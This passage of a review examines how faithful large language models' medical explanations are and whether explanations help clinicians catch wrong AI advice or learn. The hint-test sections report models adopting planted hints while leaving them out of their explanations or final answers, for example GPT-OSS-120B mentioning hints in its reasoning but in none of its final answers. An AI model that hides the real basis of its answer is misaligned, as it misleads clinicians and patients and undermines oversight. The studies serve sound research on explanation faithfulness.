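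Matton and colleagues also counted how often the model's explanations gave each fact as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between how often the explanations cite a fact and how much that fact influenced the model's answer. It is close to 1 if the explanations cite influential facts often and unimportant ones rarely, and close to 0 if there is no relation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The test used only 30 questions, so the ranking is uncertain, and Claude's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.59.

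One of the questions concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice with a blood pressure of 88/55. In the emergency department she is alert and oriented, insists that she is fat, and refuses both intravenous fluid and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment, and the options include cognitive behavioural therapy and in-patient psychiatric care. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

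| Fact | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Her refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Her vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would think the vital signs were essential. If she learned the blood pressure reading was wrong, she would expect a different recommendation but probably not get one. A mistake about the patient's mental state could matter more, but the explanations would not prompt her to check it.

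The LLM that rewrote the questions sometimes made errors, facts that tend to occur together are hard to separate, and all three models are now old. Still, the method's results are more useful than the hint test's because they show which part of an explanation is misleading.

### Hints and edits in medical exams

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a hint test on three commercial models using 100 medical exam questions. The hint was blunt, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5 changed 72% of its answers to the hinted option, Claude 4.1 Opus changed 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 82%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two models almost never did.

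The high rate of changed answers is not very surprising, since developers train these models to act on what users tell them. The models' failure to mention the hints is more worrying, because their explanations then gave medical reasons for a wrong answer. Claude was more open about the hints than the other models, but it adopted wrong ones about as often.

Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to quote the phrases in each question that supported their answers, then blacked out one quoted phrase at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. The researchers regard this as likely evidence that the explanations were unfaithful, but it is weak evidence, because an exam case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model can reach the same answer from those that remain. They acknowledge that removing single phrases can't show the combined effect of several.

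In a larger study, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions, for example from "mild" to "severe" or from "reports fever" to "does not report fever". They changed one question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, but the small model Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and chose the same drug. Across 11 models with readable reasoning, in 72.9% of cases the text did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same.

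Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in nearly all, so an unchanged answer was not necessarily wrong. The problem is the written reasoning, which in most cases gave no sign that the model had taken the new detail into account. Because a model might use a detail without repeating it, a second LLM judged the texts by meaning instead of wording, and it found almost the same rate.

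Xu and colleagues then cut the reasoning short, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, and had the model continue from there. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. Asking for an answer with no written reasoning didn't reduce accuracy either.

They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer, and they distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose a model recognises measles at once from a description of the rash and then writes three sentences about the rash. Those sentences played no part in producing the answer, but they correctly report that it depended on the rash. They would be unfaithful if the model had relied on the patient's age instead.

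There are other reasons not to generalise too far from these results. The model still had the question when it continued from the damaged text, so it could work out the answer afresh. Most of the models were small. And if a model can answer a question without writing anything, its answer need not depend much on its written reasoning. In longer cases, such as those MAI-DxO works through by ordering one test after another, the answer may depend much more on the text.

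*Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) introduces a similar test for models that read medical images. The test changes a detail in the model's written reasoning, such as which side of the body a finding is on or how severe it is, and feeds the text back to the model to see whether its answer changes to match. If it does, the answer depends on the text. Testing whether the text depends on the image would still require altering the image.

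### Tracing a pre-eclampsia answer

All these tests infer a cause from the model's inputs and outputs. Lindsey and colleagues examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation while it worked on a medical case. The patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The researchers asked which one other symptom to check for, and the model answered "visual disturbances".

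To trace how it got there, the researchers built a more readable stand-in for part of the network. It uses 30 million features, similar to those that sparse autoencoders find. The researchers calculated which active features had affected which others, grouped the ones with related meanings and drew a simplified diagram of the route to the answer:

- Features for the patient's condition became active, including pregnancy, high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests.
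- These activated features for pre-eclampsia, although the word appears nowhere in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by blood pressure.
- Features for a competing explanation, disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts, were active at the same time.
- The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine, which were the model's two most likely answers.

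A diagram of the stand-in is only a hypothesis about the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The features for other signs of pre-eclampsia also became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disease. This is good evidence that an internal diagnosis of pre-eclampsia helped cause the original answer.

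The model also wrote a rationale, giving pre-eclampsia as the likely diagnosis and visual disturbances as a warning sign that the condition was becoming severe. This rationale matched the main route the researchers traced. An LLM's explanation can be substantially faithful, but confirming that requires this kind of tracing.

In another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases, it is harder to establish whether the model's written reasoning matches how it reached its answer. A 45-year-old man has fatigue, gradually worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model recommends asking about chest pain. It explains that chest pain could point to an acute heart problem, such as a heart attack, and would make the case more urgent. The model's internal features for acute heart disease were active, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the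 model had compared how likely chest pain was under the different diagnoses, or whether the urgency of a heart attack had affected its choice.

The researchers got satisfying insight from their method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, the diagrams show only a small part of what the network does. The stand-in reproduces the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the network draws on some earlier words and not others. The pre-eclampsia case was also a textbook one with a clear leading diagnosis. A hospital could not use this method to check each day's answers, but researchers might use it to find out when a model's written reasons tend to be wrong.

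### What the user sees

A reasoning model produces a long working text and then a final answer, which usually includes a shorter explanation. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts separately for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where one of the same 12 models had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Cases per 100 |
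|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the final answer | 32 |
| Only in the reasoning | 55 |
| Only in the final answer | Fewer than 1 |
| In neither | 12 |

A doctor who read only the final answers would have missed more than half of the hints that the reasoning mentioned. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used words mentioning a hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 final answers.

The gap is probably somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which are likely to appear by chance in a text of several thousand words. But only a great many false matches could explain a difference this large. Young proposes that the gap arises because developers often reward only the final answer during training. A model may then learn to keep the hint in its reasoning, where it is useful, but leave it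 out of the answer because it could look suspicious.

Users of many current products can't read the model's full reasoning. According to the Redwood post, of the models it tested, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards and all the GPT and Gemini models provide only a summary. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) adds that a smaller model may write the summary, and that some products show only a status label such as "analysing". A clinician may therefore be reading a summary of an already incomplete account, and a hint can be left out at either stage. The Redwood researchers had to judge the newest models by these summaries, so their rates for those models are not directly comparable with the rates for older ones. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can usually read the full reasoning.

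### Does visible reasoning invite deference?

Lack and colleagues argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make an LLM look like a human thinker. They don't think this alone makes people defer to it, since nobody would ask just any person to calculate a drug dose. Readers become likely to defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do, and they may then replace their own weighing of the evidence with the system's.

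They conclude that developers should be discouraged from having models give users reasons, particularly in high-stakes settings, and that training in AI use should warn against relying on such reasons. Like London, they would base trust on clinical studies of how well a tool works. They add that a doctor might not reject a wrong answer even if its explanation were perfectly faithful.

They make an argument but report no experiment of their own. They also describe the evidence for machine superiority as inadequate, but the review they cite covers an earlier generation of systems, and MAI-DxO's results on written cases are much stronger. Some deference to a system with such results is reasonable. They warn that a fluent explanation could produce the same deference to a system whose performance doesn't justify it. Trials need to test whether this happens among physicians.

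Hiding the reasoning would also take away a way for doctors to catch errors. In Young's data, 88% of the reasoning texts contained words related to the misleading hint, so a careful reader might have caught many of the errors. A doctor who sees a bad reason, such as "the referral letter already suggests a clot", has good grounds to look again. She learns much less from a text that gives only good reasons, because it may leave out a bad one.

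A doctor can run a small version of these tests herself. In a new conversation, she can leave out her own suspicion, or the finding the explanation relies on most, and see whether the diagnosis stays the same. An LLM's answers vary, so each version needs several runs. If the LLM still suggests pre-eclampsia when she omits the blood pressure, it didn't need the reading to reach that diagnosis, though what it said about blood pressure may be medically correct.

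## Do explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong?

Few doctors will have time to rerun a case several times to test an AI's reasons. Most will read the explanation once and decide whether to follow the advice. If a convincing explanation leads a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, the patient may be harmed. The doctor may also remember the false reason and apply it to later patients, a form of mis-skilling. Clinicians can learn safely from an AI's explanations only if they can usually tell when the advice is wrong.

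Researchers have rarely tested whether explanations help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found that 15 did not mention explanations. None of the 20 assessed whether clinicians understood the explanations or changed their decisions because of them. Ud Din and colleagues searched for imaging studies in which clinicians had evaluated explanations, and found 51. Of the 34 that measured an effect on decisions, 23 reported a positive one. Only six examined safety, and two of those reported a negative effect.

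### Better scores and better judgement

An explanation can make a doctor's decisions more accurate overall without making her better at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases. A doctor who sees only its diagnoses gets 68 of those 80 cases right, and 10 of the 20 on which the AI is wrong, for a total of 78. An explanation that only makes the advice more persuasive might change the 68 to 76 and the 10 to 6. Her total would rise to 82, although she would catch fewer of the AI's errors. An explanation that helped her tell good advice from bad would raise both figures, perhaps to 72 and 12.

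Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, reported a gain that is hard to interpret. They asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 magnified images. In one phase, the software gave only its diagnosis. In a later phase, the dermatologists saw the same images again, and the software also named the signs it had detected and marked where they were. Dermatologists use these signs themselves, but the software may not have based its diagnosis on them alone.

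The dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Over 16 images, that is less than half an additional correct answer per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Everyone saw the explanations on the second viewing, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the images again. A control group that looked twice without explanations would have shown how much. The overall gain also doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the software's errors or just followed its advice more often. The second is plausible because an earlier study by the same team, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that such explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the software.

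Chanda and colleagues also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found that their gaze stopped at more points when they disagreed with the software. This suggests that disagreement made them work harder, though they may have disagreed more often about difficult images, which need more looking anyway.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from the LLM GPT-4.

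| GPT-4's advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the diagnosis alone (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

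But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed some of its answers, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right, and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. One case is worth 5 points, so the extra correct answer could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

Spitzer and colleagues first tried to remove this difference by adjusting statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. Radiologists shown the step-by-step reasoning still did better than those shown the diagnosis alone (p = 0.016). When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. Accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 89.6% with the diagnosis alone and 95.8% with the list.

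The second comparison is fairer but much smaller. Its percentages are consistent with a set of just eight cases, and the radiologists did so well on them that GPT-4 was probably right about nearly all. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence of how radiologists handle wrong advice. Spitzer and colleagues add that the comparison leaves out the cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

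Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors". The last column of the table only partly supports this. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed far fewer wrong diagnoses than those shown the list of five, but not clearly fewer than those shown the diagnosis alone. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. The three kinds of advice were also wrong about different cases, and some of those errors may have been more tempting than others.

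The step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped mainly by getting radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. This was clearest when GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation contained an error. Radiologists then followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81.2% with the briefer output. Radiologists who followed it would have given the patient the right diagnosis, but they may have learned a false reason for it. The study didn't test whether the radiologists noticed the errors.

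Each group had only 23 to 30 radiologists, so by chance one may have included better diagnosticians than another. After the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics, the advantage of showing reasoning over showing the diagnosis alone was no longer significant at the usual level. GPT-4 alone also did better than any of the groups it advised, so on these cases rejecting good advice hurt the radiologists' results more than rejecting bad advice helped.

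### When researchers plant the errors

Spitzer and colleagues used the errors GPT-4 happened to make. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, built errors into the AI so they could control what went wrong. They tested 457 hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician worked on some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a biased one. One biased model diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the AI's predictions.

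| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have made the bias fairly easy to spot, because they could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as bone in a patient with suspected pneumonia. Yet they recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, with a confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but they almost certainly left much of the harm in place.

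The clinicians' response is understandable. Saporta and colleagues' results suggest that a strange heat map is weak evidence that the advice is wrong. A clinician also has to work out what the model's response to bone means, and then decide to distrust a diagnosis that may look reasonable for an 80-year-old.

The study used written cases, and the software's biases were cruder than most that would get through testing. Subtler biases should be harder to see in a heat map, which makes the result more worrying in one respect. But clinicians who use the same software for months might learn when it fails. These clinicians had little chance to do that because they saw only a handful of cases.

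Teaching clinicians about AI's weaknesses may not fully protect them from wrong advice. In a trial published in *NEJM AI*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output. Each physician worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group received only sound advice. For the other, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. The first group scored 84.9%, and the second scored 73.3%.

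The average understates the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If both groups scored 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, the second group must have scored about 62% on the three with flawed advice to average 73.3% overall, which would be a loss of 23 points on those cases.

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial also had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. It did not compare advice with and without explanations either. Sánchez, whose review includes the trial, takes it as a sign that training does not fully protect physicians, but warns that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or limited designs.

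Sánchez also gives a reason why general warnings may not be enough. Gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and training aimed only at biased thinking has had inconsistent results. A physician may know that ChatGPT makes mistakes but lack the knowledge to recognize a mistake about a particular patient.

### The same explanations for lay people and physicians

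*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed comparison of explanation types. This Xu did not work on the study of edited exam questions. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

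The researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, after a short lesson on what to look for. They gave 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, without any information about the patient. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images for lay people and on about 79% of the images for physicians and students.

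Everyone saw the AI's prediction with one of four additions: only a confidence level, a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images that had the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from an LLM. Xu and colleagues' own image classifier made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave the LLM, GPT-4V, the photograph and the classifier's answer and told it to explain the reason for the diagnosis, a role much like that of the hired speaker in Lim and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4V's explanations couldn't show what the classifier's output depended on, and they supported wrong answers as readily as right ones.

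| Shown with the prediction | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| LLM's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points. For physicians, they count only the first diagnosis on the list.

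For lay people, every type of explanation did what the persuasive explanation did in the invented example. It increased the gain when the AI was right and the loss when it was wrong. The LLM's text had the largest effect in both directions, and the difference between its effects on right and wrong cases was significantly greater than with the confidence level alone (p = 0.032). Lay people still did better overall with the LLM's explanations, because the AI was usually right. If p is the share of cases it gets right, and the gains and losses stay the same, the average change is:

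13.4p − 21.1(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above about 61%. In the trial, p was 83%. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations could do more harm than good.

One image shows how a false explanation can persuade. The classifier had labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the LLM justified the label by pointing out that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that the LLM rarely invented signs and more often cited real criteria that were only partly present or hard to judge. A lay person who checks such a mole for asymmetry will find some, and may conclude that this much asymmetry means cancer.

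Lay people also took little notice of the quality of the explanations, which three dermatologists had rated for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, the LLM's text raised lay people's scores significantly more than a heat map or similar images did. But this means that they were trusting arguments the dermatologists considered weak.

The order was reversed for physicians, who gained most from the prediction with only a confidence level. The LLM's explanations added 8.1 points less to their accuracy, but the confidence interval runs from 21 points less to 4 points more. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures from the published version and reports that the difference is not significant. The study therefore provides no evidence that explanations improved physicians' accuracy,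 and only weak evidence that the LLM's explanations reduced it.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience and call medical expertise a "cognitive firewall". *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT news article about the published study, likewise reports that clinicians "were not tripped up". The physicians may have been resilient, but accuracy is a poor measure of resilience in this task.

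Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of the images, so wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. About half of the physicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and each of them saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong, for a total of roughly 190 answers. If 11.5% of these were right at the start, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 correct answers, or five or six for each type of explanation. Even a strong effect could go undetected with so few. The lay people started at 69.7%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

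The scoring also misses some deference by physicians. A lay person judging a mole has only two options, so being persuaded by a wrong answer means going from right to wrong. A physician can go from one wrong diagnosis to another. If she thinks a rash is psoriasis when it is Lyme disease, and the AI persuades her that it is eczema, she has adopted its error but her score stays at zero.

The physicians also made surprisingly little use of good advice. With the AI's help, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right on about 79% of the images. Even if all their correct first diagnoses were on images the AI got right, they put the correct diagnosis first on at most 42% of those images. About 60% of their lists of three diagnoses included the right answer, so they often ranked it second or third. Physicians who hesitate to adopt any advice will adopt less bad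 advice, even if they can't tell it from good advice.

Xu and colleagues compared physicians with medical students to check that task difficulty was not responsible. Participants counted as "deferential" if they got every image wrong that the AI got wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was also lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

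But people can get this label without deferring. A physician who ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each image has a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting two images wrong and a 69% chance of getting three wrong. So most physicians who ignored the AI would still be labeled deferential, and students with less knowledge would get the label even more often. For lay people, the corresponding figure is only about 9%, so the label is much more informative for them.

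This also weakens the study's finding that the most deferential users did worst without AI. Among physicians, the definition of "deferential" creates part of that relationship, because anyone skilled enough to get one of those images right could not count as deferential. It is still plausible that people who know less rely more on advice.

A better test is whether doctors adopt the AI's mistake. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI at least a quarter of the time. Some might have made the same mistake without the AI, but the figure strongly suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect doctors.

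The evidence that explanations helped the physicians judge their own answers is stronger. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with the LLM's explanations (p = 0.018). A doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask a colleague or refer the patient. However, almost all the physicians scored very low without AI, and a correlation is hard to detect when scores barely differ.

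The study has other weaknesses. It had physicians diagnose rashes from photographs without asking the patient anything, which they rarely do in practice. The researchers recruited participants online and screened out those who failed attention checks or answered too quickly. But the tables for the physicians still include an under-18 age group, so at least one participant's details must be wrong.

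### Why the results differ

These studies measure different things, so their results conflict less than they first appear to. Chanda and colleagues report a total score, whereas Jabbour and colleagues report results separately for good and bad advice. An explanation could easily improve the total score while doing little to help clinicians tell good advice from bad.

How often the advice is wrong also affects what a study can show. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, a biased model gave the advice in half of the cases with AI, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial, one group received flawed advice on half of its cases. Such studies can show the harm that wrong advice causes, but an approved product would cause it less often. Where the AI is right about 80% of the time, as in the studies by Spitzer and by Xu, a doctor can improve her score simply by following it more often, so her score doesn't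 show whether she has become worse at noticing errors.

Expertise seems to help when it concerns the exact point in dispute. A dermatologist can judge whether a mole's asymmetry is suspicious, while a lay person can only see that the explanation matches the picture. As Xu says in Zewe's article, "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". This is a problem if doctors are to learn from AI, because beginners, who have the most to learn from an explanation, are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

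The type of explanation probably matters too. In the studies Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, similar cases and named clinical signs were more clearly linked to better decisions than heat maps were. One reason may be that a doctor can check a named sign. If the software reports that a mole has an irregular border, she can look at the border. A heat map over the same mole gives her no specific claim to check. But in Xu and colleagues' study, similar images and written signs misled lay people more than heat maps did, so having something to check helps only people who know how to check it.

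### Advice before or after the doctor commits

Many researchers recommend that doctors make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning half of each group to answer first and then see the advice. The other half saw the advice from the start, then answered again after the software hid it.

The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Physicians who answered first scored 2.0 points lower, with a confidence interval from 9.1 lower to 5.0 higher, and for lay people the difference was half a point. Hiding the advice and asking people to reconsider also changed little, so the AI's influence seems to have lasted at least a few moments after the advice was hidden. This mostly did no harm, since the advice was usually right.

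It is uncertain whether seeing the advice first makes people more deferential. Among physicians who received the LLM's explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 points higher when the advice came first, which Columbia DBMI describes as "particularly strong deference". But the difference shrank to 12.1 points after adjustment for the physicians' characteristics, and chance could explain it (p = 0.150). When the advice came with only a confidence level, the order made practically no difference. Among lay people, deference was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but this difference was also not significant after adjustment. The problem with the deferential label applies to these results too.

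Spitzer and colleagues cite research with a contrasting result on accuracy, in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians substantially if they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, and hardly at all if they came afterwards. The two results are compatible, because a doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis is harder to persuade, which protects her from bad advice but also makes her lose some of the benefit of good advice. Which effect matters more depends on how often the AI is right when she and the AI disagree.

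A doctor who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's gets practice at diagnosing and can compare her reasons with the AI's. A single accuracy score does not measure these benefits to her learning. Zewe reports a related suggestion, that the software should ask for the user's hypothesis and then point out other conditions to consider. This would give the doctor a reason to look again without telling her what to conclude.

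## Do AI explanations improve clinicians' unaided skill?

Few medical studies of AI explanations then test doctors or students without the AI. The clearest experiments on learning from explanations tested lay people choosing meals and exercises.

### Which meal has more fat?

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) showed people pairs of meals and asked which meal contained more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example, that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each of eight facts came up in three questions, which were mixed in with questions about the other facts. The first question on each fact measured what people already knew, the second came with some form of help or feedback, and the third tested them without help again.

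Every experiment included two kinds of feedback without AI. With minimal feedback, people found out only whether their answer was right. With explanation feedback, they also read the relevant fact. On the remaining facts, people got help from a "Meal Assistant" but weren't told whether their answer was right. The researchers wrote the assistant's advice themselves. The advice was always correct, although the instructions warned that it might not be, and it included the same explanations as the explanation feedback.

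The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement possible. For example, someone who got 50% of the first set of questions right and 75% of the third set had a gain of (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the fall by the starting score instead. The table gives the average gains.

| Help from the Meal Assistant | Gain while helped | Gain alone afterwards | Gain alone after minimal feedback | Gain alone after explanation feedback |
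|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with explanation (251 people) | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| The same, but only after people had chosen (268) | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221) | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

People made better choices while they had any of the three kinds of help, with effect sizes (r) from 0.22 to 0.33 (0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). But only the explanation without a recommendation produced more learning than minimal feedback did (r = 0.23, p = 0.0007). Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new volunteers (the paper gives both 300 and 270 as the number) and found the same differences.

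The second experiment bears on the common advice that doctors should decide before seeing an AI's recommendation. People who chose a meal and then saw the recommendation learned no more than people who got minimal feedback. They also learned less than people who got explanation feedback (r = 0.28), although both groups had answered first and then read the same fact. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may pay more attention to being told whether their answer was right than to an optional second opinion, or may pay more attention to a human expert than to an AI. People may also have accepted or rejected the recommended meal without working through the explanation.

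### Does mental effort explain the difference?

Gajos and Mamykina think people learn when they have to work out the answer. People can follow a recommendation without thinking about the reason for it, but if they read only that avocados are a significant source of fat, they have to find the avocado, compare the meals and draw the conclusion. The idea came partly from a navigation experiment. People who saw their position on a map found their way as well as people who also got arrows showing where to turn, and they learned more about the area.

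Gajos and Mamykina inferred this effort from the learning rather than measuring it directly. One result supports their account. In the explanation-only condition, people who enjoy demanding thinking gained more than others (0.388 against 0.255, p = 0.02), but there was no significant difference between these groups with either kind of feedback. The screen design may also have contributed to the learning, because green arrows pointed to the explanation in this condition and to the recommended meal in the others. Gajos and Mamykina doubt that this mattered much, since people learned from explanation feedback without arrows pointing to the explanation.

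These results apply only loosely to doctors. The final questions came within minutes, so they didn't test what anyone would remember after three months. The participants had no special expertise and nothing at stake, and the researchers accept that experts making serious decisions may think harder about the advice. Participants also chose between only two meals, so one fact could be enough to decide. With dozens of possible diagnoses, one fact may not be enough, and a fact specific enough to identify the diagnosis may give away the answer.

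The explanations were also true statements about food, not reports of how a model had reached its output, so the experiments tested how well explanations teach established knowledge. People learned little from even a short, correct and relevant explanation when it came with the answer, which is a reason for caution about teaching this way.

### Explaining why the likely answer is wrong

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), again including Gajos, kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people such as Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and flexibility and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI recommended Pilates for her.

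An ordinary explanation, which the researchers call "unilateral", listed the ways Pilates suited Natalie. A contrastive explanation compared Pilates with resistance training, the choice many people would make. According to this explanation, resistance training might build more muscle, but Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

To write such explanations, the software needs to predict the user's mistake. Buçinca and colleagues trained one model on an exercise expert's choices and another on lay people's unaided choices. The second model supplied the likeliest answer other than the AI's recommendation. The software then compared the two exercises on each relevant feature, such as intensity or flexibility:

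Δⱼ = wⱼ × [gⱼ(recommended) − gⱼ(likely)]

Here gⱼ is how well an exercise suits the person on feature j, and wⱼ is the weight the expert's choices imply for that feature. A positive Δⱼ favours the recommended exercise, and a negative one favours the likely choice. GPT-4 wrote a short text covering only the features that differed.

The researchers recruited 800 people online and kept 628 for the analysis. Each person answered five questions alone, then 14 with the help assigned to their group, then five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

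| Group | Correct alone afterwards, adjusted for the first five questions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| Unilateral explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own choice, made first | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than those who saw unilateral explanations (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60, p = 0.02). On a five-question test, that is less than half a question. The two groups did about equally well while they had the AI's help.

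The comparison with the group that had no AI is less reliable. The researchers excluded people who scored below 20% during the middle part of the study, but only from the groups with AI. This may have exaggerated how much the remaining participants learned from the AI. The advantage of the predicted choice over a random alternative was also not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09).

These results don't fit neatly with the effort account. Gajos and Mamykina say their explanations were contrastive too, since a reason for choosing one of two meals is also a reason against the other. Yet people did not learn from those explanations when a recommendation came with them. People may have learned in the exercise study because its explanations named the likely mistake. They also had 14 chances to learn the same few principles, whereas participants in the meal study got help only once with each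 fact.

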